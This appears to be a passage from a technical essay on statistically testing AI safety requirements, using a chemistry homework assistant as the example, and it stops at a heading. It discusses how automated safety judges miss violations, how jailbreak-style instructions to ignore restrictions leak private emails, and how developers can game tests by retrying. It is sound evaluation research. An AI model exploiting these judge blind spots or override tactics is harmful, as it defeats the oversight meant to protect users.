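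The confirmed rate is therefore s · r, so to show that r is at most ε, the developer has to show that the confirmed rate is at most s · ε. At a sensitivity of 0.95, the allowance falls from 20 confirmed violations a month to 19, and at 0.2 it falls to 4. A sensitivity of 0.2 is plausible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports about that value for a judge that checked agents handling transactions, though that is a different task from spotting dangerous chemistry. It concludes that one can infer almost nothing about the true rate from a near-zero rate reported by such a judge.

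Sensitivity is also hard to measure on real traffic. If the judge misses 10 of the 20 violations, those 10 are among almost 2 million unflagged conversations, and a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 5% chance of containing one. Developers instead have to test the judge on known violations, such as transcripts that chemists have written for the test. The estimate is accurate only if real violations resemble these.

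### How accurate model-based judges are

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 give enough detail to work out both kinds of error. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini against human labels, *SARSteer* (2025) checked a judge of answers from models that process audio, and *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked a judge of answers to harmful requests in different tenses and languages.

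| Study | Answers checked by people | Violations that the judge caught | Harmless answers that it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | 200 | 99 of 112 (88%) | 1 of 88 (1%) |
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 183 of 186 (98%) | 43 of 314 (14%) |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | about 87% | about 13% |

The last row is an estimate from the published precision. The study reports a false negative rate of 9.6%, but this is the 26 missed violations divided by all 270 answers instead of by only the harmful ones.

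None of these judges has a false alarm rate near the 1 in 1,000 in the worked example, and samples this small couldn't have confirmed such a low rate anyway. This problem is hard to see from agreement figures, such as GPT-4o-mini's 93% agreement with people. Because 13 of its 14 errors were missed violations, the study calls its harm rates mild underestimates, but they are underestimates only if harm is fairly common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates true rates below f / (f + 1 − s) and understates those above it. With the counts in the table, this threshold is about 9% for GPT-4o-mini. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, its measured rate would be about 12 in 1,000.

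Judges can do much worse on the outputs of deliberate attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four published judges with 6,642 human labels and found that they did little better than chance on average. One of them, JailJudge, scored between 0.48 and 0.64 on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, on a measure where 0.5 means ranking a harmful answer above a harmless one half the time. The judges could all agree and still be wrong, so adding more judges doesn't replace human labels.

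These results come from an unusually hard sample. People labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. By the paper's counts, they found just 22% of these answers harmful (its printed percentages appear to be swapped). The judges and the tested models are also older than those now in use. But the finding about false alarms matters for any test with many attempts. One of the attacks made up to 10,000 tries per request. If a judge had a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it would almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers, and the attack would be wrongly counted as a success.

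More recent judges have done better on other material. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with one human annotator on 95 of 100 answers and with another on 96. But it returned an empty label in 5% of the 6,920 cases, and the study counted these as "false". At that rate, 1,000 of the assistant's 20,000 relevant conversations would have no verdict, which is fifty times the number of permitted violations. A requirement therefore has to specify how to count missing verdicts, as well as the judge's version and instructions.

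Human labels also contain errors. The two experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which a model's errors fell by 30%, with no change to the model, after three eye specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of majority vote. For the assistant, two chemists could label each disputed conversation separately and then resolve their differences using the reference sheet.

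### A paired limit on wrongful refusals

An assistant that never answers has a violation rate of zero, so a developer could meet any content restriction by making the product useless. A similar problem arose in the crossing study, which required the boxes that people draw around pedestrians in the training pictures to contain the whole person. A huge box would always meet that requirement but would mark free road as occupied, so Gauerhof and colleagues also required each box to be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that fits. They left out a requirement against stopping unnecessarily, though a complete specification for the car would need one.

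A wrongful refusal is a conversation in which the assistant withholds the answer even though the user wants nothing on the reference sheet. The developer might allow this in 1 of every 200 of the other 1.98 million conversations, or 9,900 a month. But an average over all of them protects some students poorly. If 9,000 conversations a month are about why a listed substance is dangerous or what to do after exposure, the assistant could refuse every one of them and still meet the limit, as long as it wrongly refused no more than 900 others. These conversations need their own limit, perhaps 1 in 20.

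A stricter filter usually prevents some violations but causes more wrongful refusals, so the developer has to test the limits on both using the same version of the assistant with the same settings. Otherwise the assistant could pass the violation test with a strict filter and the refusal test with the filter switched off.

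## The input distribution and the operational design domain

A violation rate also depends on which conversations the assistant receives. The same assistant could break the rule every week at one school and never at another, because the students ask different things. The testable form therefore specifies the inputs in two places, the operational design domain (ODD) and the input distribution.

ISO defines an ODD as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". ISO clarifies in a note that "designed" means "specified" here, so the ODD contains only the conditions the developer has written down, even if the system can handle others. These conditions can concern place, time, the environment or the system itself, such as the vehicle's speed or its computing capabilities.

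The ODD lists operating conditions but not how often each occurs. Suppose a detector's ODD covers dry and wet motorways, and the detector misses 1 vehicle in 10,000 on dry roads and 1 in 1,000 on wet ones. It misses 1.9 vehicles in 10,000 in a region where 10% of driving is on wet roads, and 5.5 in 10,000 where half is. Both regions lie within the ODD, and the difference comes entirely from the input distribution. When this distribution describes real use, engineers call it the operational profile.

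### When more users seek the instructions

The assistant's two bounds, 1 in 1,000 conversations that seek the instructions and 1 in 100,000 of all conversations, are equivalent only while 1% of conversations seek them. If the assistant is exactly at both bounds and a popular video about poisons raises that share to 5%, it will have 100,000 such conversations a month and 100 violations, or 1 in 20,000 of all conversations. It then exceeds the overall bound by a factor of five, although the model has not changed.

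The model still meets the bound of 1 in 1,000 conversations that seek the instructions. That bound is better for comparing two versions of the model, because it depends less on how many people ask. The overall bound tracks the harm more closely, since five times as many people now have the instructions. A developer can reasonably set both bounds.

The narrower bound also has a weakness, because someone has to decide which conversations "seek" the instructions. If an overly broad classifier put 40,000 conversations in this group instead of 20,000, the rate for the same 20 violations would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and the assistant would look twice as safe. Seeking therefore needs to be defined as carefully as a violation.

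### Can deterministic software have a failure rate?

Many safety engineers would object to giving software a failure rate. Nobody can predict exactly when a metal part will break, so it makes sense to give that event a probability, but software doesn't wear out. Given the same input and the same internal state, a program produces the same output every time, so a defect causes a failure whenever the triggering input arrives and never otherwise. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel et al., 2022) gives this as the reason existing safety standards set no probabilistic targets for software. Critics of software failure rates add that the statistics rest on unwarranted assumptions and produce overly optimistic predictions.

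The usual reply is that the randomness lies in the demands on the software. A program that miscalculates the age of anyone born on 29 February fails for about 1 patient in 1,461 at a hospital whose patients' birthdays are spread evenly over the calendar, but for every member of a club for people born on leap days. The program is deterministic in both places, and its failure rate differs because the operational profile differs.

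Kläs and colleagues apply this reply to learned components. Engineers should avoid and remove as many faults as they can. Some will remain, but engineers can estimate how likely real use is to activate one. Kläs and colleagues argue that this approach particularly suits learned components because faults very probably remain in them and good techniques exist for estimating how often those faults will cause a failure.

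The dispute over whether software has a failure rate is older than machine learning. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has an annex on the statistical evaluation of software. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes the annex as sparse and sometimes misleading, and aims to replace it with more helpful material. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Pai (2023) reported that people drafting guidance on machine learning in aircraft disagreed about whether a model has a failure rate. EASA, the European aviation regulator, accepted failure rates for machine learning models, which Pai thought contradicted its position that software has none.

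Pai has a point, because a trained network at temperature zero is ordinary deterministic software, apart from small rounding differences. It is more consistent to say that both kinds of software have a failure rate only for a stated operational profile. In the formula r = Σₓ D(x) · v(x), v(x) is 0 or 1 for every input to a deterministic assistant, so r is the total probability of the inputs that cause a violation. Sampling at a higher temperature adds a second source of randomness, but r depends on D either way.

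The objection still has some force, because failure statistics usually assume that successive demands are independent. Suppose a student finds a wording that always gets the instructions and posts it in a class chat, and 30 classmates try it that evening. This one defect would cause 30 violations, exceeding the month's allowance of 20, even though the wording had almost no probability in the previous month's profile.

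### Adding up the failures in each part of the domain

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use the operational profile to estimate a failure rate for classifiers, which are networks that give each input a label. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate how often the classifier fails in each cell, and weight each estimate by how often real inputs fall there:

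λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ · λᵢ

Here λ is the probability that the classifier mislabels the next input in real use. λᵢ is the probability that it mislabels an input from cell i, and Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in that cell.

In their simplest demonstration, a classifier labels points on a square. They divide the square into 250 × 250 cells. They base the cell size on the smallest distance between data points with different labels, so that each cell should have only one correct label. They estimate how often inputs fall in each cell from the density of the collected points. Then they draw random points within the cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong. If a cell contains data points with different labels, they cautiously assume that the classifier always fails there. The failure rate, weighted by how often inputs fall in each cell, is 0.49%. A plain average over the cells would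 be lower, at 0.30%, because the classifier does worse where inputs are more common.

The method needs seven assumptions. There must be a minimum distance between inputs with different correct labels, which engineers can estimate from their data, and any cell smaller than this must have a single correct label. Many cells contain no data, so Dong and colleagues take the classifier's majority answer as the correct label there. This requires the classifier to do better than random guessing in every cell, because the method would count consistent errors in a region as correct answers. The data must also reflect real use, inputs must be spread evenly within each cell, and the estimates must be independent of one another. For images, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so Dong and colleagues compress the images and evaluate only a sample of the cells. The seventh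 assumption is that this sampling causes most of the uncertainty.

Dong and colleagues admit that independence is hard to justify in practice. They also note that developers often collect balanced training data, in which rare kinds of input are as frequent as common ones, so the data don't reflect real use. Engineers can correct for this with records from similar products and expert judgement, and the corrected data don't need labels.

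The assumption about distance is especially doubtful for text. Slightly altering a few pixels rarely changes what a picture shows, but replacing one substance's name with another's can turn a homework question into a request for forbidden instructions. A developer can still use the weighted sum with cells chosen by hand. The figures below are invented.

| Conversations that seek the instructions | Share of these conversations | Violation rate | Violations per 100,000 of these conversations |
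|---|---|---|---|
| Short, in English, no uploaded document | 70% | 1 in 5,000 | 14 |
| Long, in English, no uploaded document | 20% | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| In Spanish, no uploaded document | 8% | 1 in 400 | 20 |
| With an uploaded document | 2% | 1 in 100 | 20 |

The total is 74 per 100,000, or 0.74 in 1,000, so the assistant meets its bound. In a test with equal numbers of conversations from each row, the rate would be 3.4 in 1,000 and the assistant would fail. If students began to upload documents in 6% of these conversations instead of 2%, and there were fewer short English ones, the rate would rise to 1.13 in 1,000. The assistant would then fail even the narrower bound, although neither the model nor the number of people seeking the instructions had changed.

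These cells are far larger than those on the square, and their inputs vary a lot. Testers therefore have to represent the Spanish row by sampling conversations in the proportions in which students write them, rather than by picking any convenient Spanish conversation.

### What an ODD for a language model could list

An ODD for the assistant could follow ISO's approach and cover the users, their inputs and the system itself. Its entries would include the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, and retrieved documents, which are texts that the software looks up and adds to the model's input.

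| Condition | Entry for the chemistry assistant | How the software could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | English and Spanish | A language detector on every message and answer |
| User groups | Students with a school account | Login |
| System prompt | One approved version | Server settings |
| Model and sampling | One model version at a temperature of 0.7 | Server settings |
| Tools | A calculator, but no web search or running of code | Server settings |
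| Conversation length | At most 40 messages | A counter |
| Retrieved documents | Pages from three approved textbooks | A fixed list of sources |
| Uploaded documents | At most 10 pages | A page counter |

Each entry in the table can change the violation rate. A longer conversation gives a student more chances to ask for one step at a time, and an uploaded document adds text that the developer has never seen. A test result also applies only to the conditions in the table. If the developer sells the same model to laboratories, but with a different system prompt and a web search tool, the homework product's results don't establish a violation rate for the laboratory product.

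Software can check every entry in this table. An entry such as "conversations about school chemistry" would be much worse, because it is vague and because it would put requests for the listed substances outside the ODD. The requirement would then no longer cover the conversations it was written for. ISO makes this kind of exclusion harder for car manufacturers. If a driver switches on a system outside its ODD, ISO counts this as misuse whether or not the car could have prevented it, and manufacturers still have to consider misuse they can reasonably foresee. But ISO's definition of misuse excludes people who intend to cause harm, so the assistant's developer needs a separate adversary model for them.

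### Prompt distributions written as programs

Testers still have to turn the ODD and the profile into prompts. A file of 500 prompts doesn't record which larger population they represent or how often each kind occurs in it. Chaudhary and colleagues designed the programming language Lumos so that testers can write down the distribution the prompts are drawn from.

A Lumos program begins with a graph. Its nodes might be questions, diseases or obstacles on a road, and its edges link the ones that are related. On each run, the program picks nodes at random, using weights the tester has set, and inserts them into a template to make a prompt. It sends the prompt to the model and passes the answer to a judge. After a fixed number of runs, Lumos calculates a confidence interval for the probability of an acceptable answer. For a conversation with three turns, the program can pick a question at random,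 then a related one, then a third that is related to the second and hasn't come up yet.

The calculation is valid only if the runs are independent and all follow the same distribution. A language model judge therefore has to start a fresh session for every run and stay the same version throughout.

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test two small models that accept images, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on scenes from a driving simulator. They wrote a separate program for each combination of question and weather, and drew 200 samples from each. One question was whether a right turn was possible, and the correct answer was always yes. Qwen2-VL answered correctly about 83% of the time in clear weather (95% confidence interval 78% to 88%) but only 6% of the time in heavy rain (3% to 10%).

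Rain had the opposite effect on a question about whether the car needed to stop. The interval for correct answers rose from 49–61% to 79–90% for Qwen2-VL, and from 19–30% to 58–71% for Llava. Perhaps rain made both models' answers more cautious, which would make them correct more often when there was a barrier ahead and less often when the road was clear.

Chaudhary and colleagues seem to overstate the right-turn result when they call it a critical safety risk, since the model's mistake was to advise against a turn that was possible. But the result makes the weights important. Qwen2-VL would answer the right-turn question correctly about 79% of the time overall if it rained heavily 5% of the time, but only about 52% if it rained heavily 40% of the time.

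Another experiment tested whether models would reveal private email addresses. Each of ten Lumos programs took one prompt based on emails from the energy company Enron and added random mixtures of instructions before it to make the model ignore its restrictions. Chaudhary and colleagues drew 50 prompts from each program. When they judged one sampled answer per prompt, the 95% interval for the probability of keeping the address private was 94% to 99% for both Llama-3.2 (3B) and Qwen-3 (4B).

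Chaudhary and colleagues also ran Beaver, a tool that bounds the probability of a leak over all the answers a model could give to a prompt. Averaged over the ten programs, the probability of keeping the address private was between 52% and 76% for Qwen-3 and between 39% and 90% for Llama. Qwen-3 thus had at least a 24% chance of revealing an address, compared with at most 6% by the sampling method. They expected this difference, because the sampled answers reflect only the models' default settings for choosing tokens, while Beaver considers every possible answer. A developer who reports the lower leak rate should therefore include those settings in the ODD and test again if anyone changes them.

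### When the description misses what the network responds to

People write both ODDs and Lumos programs in terms natural to them, such as rain, Spanish or a long conversation. In their 2024 position paper *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid argue that relying too much on these terms leads to false confidence. A network receives arrays of numbers, and the differences that matter to its output may have no name in the ODD. They show an image detector that labelled street art on a building as a bus. They also warn engineers not to assume that fog or rain will cause a network the same difficulty as it causes human drivers. The better braking answers in heavy rain are consistent with this warning.

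Ryan and McDermid would still begin with a human description, but would then probe the trained network to find out where it actually works. Engineers could use the gaps between the description and the network's actual performance to design safeguards, and retrain the network only if a gap was dangerous and they had no better remedy. Ryan and McDermid propose this approach without an experiment and say they are unsure how feasible it is. One difficulty is translating findings from inside the network into terms a safety engineer can use.

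How much this objection matters depends on where the test inputs come from. Suppose that 1 in 500 of the conversations that seek the instructions contains a table pasted from a spreadsheet, and that the assistant breaks the rule in half of these. These cases alone produce 1 violation per 1,000 conversations, which is the whole allowance. Testers who write prompts from the ODD table might never paste in a spreadsheet, but a random sample of 5,000 real conversations of this kind would contain about ten such cases and about five violations. Random sampling from real use gives the right average without anyone knowing what the network responds to. It also accounts for differences in wording, since paraphrasing a request can change its violation rate.

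Before release, though, the developer has no real conversations to sample, so it has to take a profile from a pilot or a similar product and fill the gaps with judgement. Burton accepts that nobody can perfectly characterise the input distribution of a system as complex as an automated car, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate in use. The developer could test the assistant with several plausible profiles and require it to pass with all of them. In the table of invented figures, the assistant passes when 2% of conversations contain uploads and fails when 6% do, so the developer would need good evidence about uploads before release.

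### When an input leaves the domain

A requirement limited to the operational design domain (ODD) doesn't restrict what the assistant does outside it. If the ODD lists only English and Spanish, and a student writes in Portuguese and gets the prohibited instructions, the response doesn't violate the requirement. The developer therefore needs a second requirement for what the assistant does when a conversation falls outside the ODD.

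In cars, ISO calls the response a fallback. The driver or the system either continues driving or brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", a state that reduces the risk when the car can't complete its trip. A fallback is simpler for the assistant, which can show a fixed message and stop answering, than for a car on a motorway.

Detecting that a conversation has left the domain is harder. A student may write six messages in English and then switch to Portuguese, so the software has to check every message. It also has to check the answers, because a student can ask in English for a reply in Portuguese.

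Kläs and colleagues show how to include missed cases in a failure rate. They consider a component that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany, and that may miss at most 2 signs in 1,000 without giving a warning. Sometimes the component will operate outside this domain, for example when the car crosses into France or the authorities introduce a new design of sign. Testers can't draw a representative sample of everything outside the domain, so Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, that the component always fails there. If q is the share of inputs outside the domain and r is the failure rate inside it, then

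overall failure rate ≤ r · (1 − q) + q

With q at 5 in 10,000, the component has to achieve about 1.5 in 1,000 inside the domain to stay within 2 in 1,000 overall. If half of the cases outside the domain occur because the car has left Germany, a satellite positioning check that catches 99% of these reduces q by about half. The component then needs to achieve only about 1.75 in 1,000.

The assistant's bound is stricter, so missed cases matter more. Suppose 1% of the 20,000 conversations that seek the instructions, or 200 a month, are in languages outside the ODD. Without a language check, all 200 could be violations, which is ten times the 20 allowed. If a check catches 99% of these conversations and the assistant declines to answer them, two remain. Counting both as violations leaves 18 for the 19,800 conversations inside the domain, or about 1 in 1,100. If the check catches only 90%, the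 20 missed conversations could use up the whole allowance.

The developer can measure how well a language detector works by running it on texts in many languages. A detector that flags any input unlike the test data is much harder to evaluate. Kläs and colleagues point out that engineers can measure how often such a detector raises false alarms, but not what share of out-of-domain inputs it catches, because they have no representative sample of those inputs. They recommend using these detectors as a last line of defence without relying on them in the calculation.

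They also treat q as growing over time, as road signs and traffic change. The assistant's 1% could also grow, for instance if a school in Lisbon bought the product, so the developer would have to re-estimate it from time to time.

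## The bound, the confidence level and the number of tests

The chemistry assistant's developer can now define a violation and draw conversations from a plausible profile, but still has to decide how many conversations to test before claiming that the violation rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Suppose for now that the judge makes no mistakes, that each test conversation is drawn independently from conversations that seek the instructions, and that none of the tested conversations contains a violation.

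### The zero-failure rule

If the violation rate is r, each conversation passes with probability 1 − r, and n independent conversations all pass with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a test of 100 conversations comes out clean about 90% of the time, so a clean result means little. A test of 2,995 comes out clean slightly less than 5% of the time. A tester who gets that result can reject every rate of 1 in 1,000 or more, because such a rate would have produced at least one violation in 95 tests out of 100. The highest rate that she can't reject is the solution of (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which is

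upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the natural logarithm of 1 − r is close to −r when r is small.

| Bound to show with 95% confidence | Tests needed with no violations | Tests needed with one violation | Months of the assistant's relevant traffic, with no violations |
|---|---|---|---|
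| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 474,000 | 15 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | about 4.74 million | 150 |

The last column assumes that 20,000 conversations a month seek the instructions. Testing the developer's other bound, 1 in 100,000 of all 2 million monthly conversations, requires 299,572 conversations drawn from all traffic. Both tests use about four and a half days of traffic, but the judge has to read a hundred times as many conversations in the second.

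An imperfect judge increases the number of conversations needed. If chemists remove the false alarms but the judge catches only 95% of violations, the test for a bound of 1 in 1,000 needs 3,152 clean conversations. If the judge catches only 20%, the test needs about 15,000.

### When the test finds violations

A zero-failure test is the shortest possible, but it often fails good systems. An assistant with a true violation rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, has about a 26% chance of producing at least one violation in 2,995 conversations. If the developer plans for 4,742 conversations and permits one violation, the same assistant fails only about 8% of the time.

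Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give similar figures for a test meant to distinguish a good system from one that fails ten times as often. They set the test to reject 5% of good systems. It then accepts more than half of the bad systems if testers stop at the first failure, but only about 2% if they wait for the third.

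For any number of violations, testers can use a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If n conversations contain x violations, the upper bound p is the solution of

Σₖ₌₀ˣ C(n,k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α

The left side is the probability of seeing x or fewer violations if the true rate is p. C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k conversations out of n, and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With x = 0, the equation reduces to the zero-failure rule. One violation raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.74/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

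If the assistant commits exactly 20 violations in a month of 20,000 conversations, its observed rate equals the allowance of 1 in 1,000, but the 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 1.45 in 1,000. The developer can show with 95% confidence that the true rate is within the allowance only if there are at most 12 violations that month.

The formula above gives a one-sided bound, which suits a requirement that only sets a maximum. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version, which also gives a lower bound and replaces α with α/2 in each equation. The upper bound after a test with no failures is then about 3.7/n, and the developer needs 3,688 conversations instead of 2,995. A requirement should state whether its bound is one-sided or two-sided.

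Other formulas can perform much worse on rare events. The textbook margin of error, based on the bell curve, is zero when a test finds no violations, so it would give a rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty. Hoeffding's inequality is valid, but *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) calls it loose when the permitted error is small. With Hoeffding's inequality, the developer would need about 1.5 million conversations without a violation to show that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

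### Why "99% safe" is ambiguous

A supplier who calls a model "99% safe" may mean that at most 1 conversation in 100 contains a violation. For the assistant, this would permit 200 violations a month. The supplier may instead mean 99% confidence that the violation rate is below some unstated bound. Or the phrase may mean only that the model passed 99 of 100 test prompts, in which case the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is nearly 5%.

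The same test result supports different bounds at different confidence levels. After 3,000 clean conversations, the developer can claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 650 with 99% confidence, 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, or 1 in 4,300 with 50% confidence. The last claim sounds the most impressive but has the weakest support. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), notes that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, 693 clean conversations would support a bound of 1 in 1,000.

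Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra tests than tightening the bound. With a bound of 1 in 1,000, going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the number of clean tests needed from 2,995 to 4,603. Tightening the bound to 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence level multiplies the number by ten.

### A Bayesian bound

The 95% is how often the test procedure gives a correct bound, not the chance that this particular assistant meets the requirement. As Kalra and Paddock explain, once testers have the data, their interval either contains the true rate or doesn't.

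Many managers want the other kind of statement, and Bayesian statistics provides it at a price. The tester first writes down how plausible each violation rate seemed before the test, in a distribution called the prior. A common choice is the beta distribution, with two parameters a and b. After x violations in n conversations, the updated distribution is again a beta distribution:

Beta(a, b) → Beta(a + x, b + n − x)

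With a = b = 1, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before testing. After a clean test, there is a 95% probability that the rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), so the developer needs 2,994 conversations instead of 2,995.

The two methods give almost the same number here, but with other priors they can differ. Suppose 99 in 100 assistants of this kind have a violation rate of 1 in 500, and the rest have a rate of 1 in 10,000. The developer picks one and gets 2,995 clean conversations. The confidence calculation is unchanged, but there is still about a 25% chance that this assistant's rate is 1 in 500. A prior can also favour the developer. Starting with Beta(1, 2001) in effect credits the assistant with 2,000 clean conversations that never took place, so the requirement should make the developer justify the prior.

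Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer the Bayesian method because it gives a probability for the event that people care about. They show that if a program has run for some time without failing, and the observer had no prior knowledge, there is a 50:50 chance that it will fail before running for that long again. By the same reasoning, an assistant that passes the test with 3,000 clean conversations has only about a 13% chance of getting through the next month's 20,000 relevant conversations without a violation, so the developer should still expect violations.

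### Rates too low to test

Safety engineers ran into the limits of this arithmetic long before language models existed, because aircraft systems have much stricter bounds. A usual bound for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. This isn't excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to a calculation cited by Littlewood and Strigini.

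Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a failure probability of 1 in a billion for a 10-hour flight. Testers would wait more than a million years, on average, for one copy to fail, and 114 years even with 10,000 copies running at once. Prior belief doesn't help much. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe before testing that the system already meets that target.

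Both papers allow that testing can measure software reliability when the target is modest. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers who can quantify reliability may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. Butler and Finelli would classify the assistant's allowance of one violation every 36 hours as low reliability, where failures happen often enough to be counted.

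A language model is also faster to test than a flight controller. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can establish very strict bounds in feasible time if a system receives inputs slowly in use and testers can run them fast. At one minute per conversation, 1,000 copies of the assistant would finish 3 million conversations in 50 hours. However, Butler and Finelli add that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Chemists who spent three minutes on each conversation would need 150,000 hours to read them all. Developers therefore depend on automated judges, or on methods that need fewer samples.

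### Driverless cars and the 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure rule to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the number of miles without a death needed to show a rate no higher than that, with 95% confidence, is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same cars.

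*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two car companies relied on the bell curve, an inaccurate approximation for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula, and 96 deaths are enough for the approximation to work. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one contributor makes a better objection. He or she argues that nobody builds a self-driving car without abundant precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence.

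Driving 275 million miles no longer seems impossible. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles in five American cities by the end of June 2026 and were adding about 50 million every quarter. At that pace, they would have passed 275 million early in July.

Those miles included at least one death, however. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The human figure of 1.09 includes deaths whoever was at fault, so a fair comparison has to count this one even if the Waymo did nothing wrong. The article's crash data cover only June 2025 to May 2026, so the rest of the miles may include other deaths. Even if this were the only death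 in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound would be about 1.75 per 100 million. Waymo would then need about 435 million miles in total, with no further deaths, to bring the bound down to 1.09. At its present pace, it would reach that total no earlier than spring 2027.

The comparison would still be rough, because city streets differ from the whole American road network. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) says that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. For crashes with injuries, Waymo reports a rate of 0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over 271 million miles, that rate amounts to about 180 crashes, enough to estimate Waymo's own rate to within about 15%. Waymo compiled these figures itself, but a study by the American insurers' research institute found a similar reduction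 of 81% over 50 million earlier miles.

### Paraphrases are not independent tests

All the calculations so far assume independent tests. Suppose the developer writes 1,200 questions, has a language model produce 25 paraphrases of each, and gets 30,000 clean results. These results probably support a weaker bound than the 1 in 10,000 given by the rule of three, because an assistant that refuses one wording of a question is likely to refuse the next. The later paraphrases therefore add less information than the first.

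Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here m is the number of paraphrases per question. The correlation ρ is 0 if the result for one paraphrase doesn't help to predict the result for another, and 1 if all the paraphrases of a question pass or fail together. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 13, so the 30,000 prompts provide about as much information as 2,300 independent ones. The bound is then about 1 in 770, so the test doesn't even establish 1 in 1,000.

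The formula is only approximate for rare events, and a test run with no failures gives no way to estimate ρ because every result is the same. A safer calculation counts each question as one test, which fails if any of its paraphrases fails. If all 1,200 questions pass, the bound is 1 in 400.

The best remedy is to draw each conversation separately from the input distribution, as Chaudhary and colleagues designed Lumos to do. If the developer can run 30,000 prompts, 30,000 questions with one wording each are far more useful than 1,200 questions with 25 wordings each. Repeating a question is instead useful for finding out how often the assistant breaks the rule on that question.

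### Stopping when the result looks good

If the assistant's true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, it has a 5% chance of passing one test of 2,995 conversations. A developer who starts again after each failed test and reports only the pass has about a 64% chance of passing within 20 attempts.

Keeping all the results doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the developer plans for 2,995 conversations, finds one violation, and extends the test to 4,742, where one violation is permitted. If a second violation appears, the developer extends the test again to the length that permits two. Each test alone has a 5% error rate, but this assistant has about a 7.6% chance of passing one of the first two tests and about a 9.4% chance of passing one of the first three. A developer who kept extending the test indefinitely would eventually pass.

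The simplest remedy is to fix the number of conversations and the permitted number of violations before the test starts. If the developer wants a second chance, it can divide the 5% between two planned checks. The assistant passes if it has no violations in the first 3,688 conversations, or at most one in the first 5,570. Each check has an error rate of at most 2.5%, so the total can't exceed 5%, and the true total is lower because the two errors overlap.

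A confidence sequence lets the tester look after every result and stop whenever she likes. It is a series of bounds, one after each conversation, calculated so that all of them are correct at once with 95% confidence. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* compares a bound of this family with Clopper–Pearson on 200 simulated results with a true error rate of 10%. The average upper limit was 15.6%, against 14.3% for Clopper–Pearson, so the flexibility raised the limit relatively little in that case. The difference may change for error rates near 1 in 1,000.

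Bayesian updating gives the same answer regardless of why the tester stopped testing, provided that she includes every result, even those from failed runs.

### Tuning on the test set

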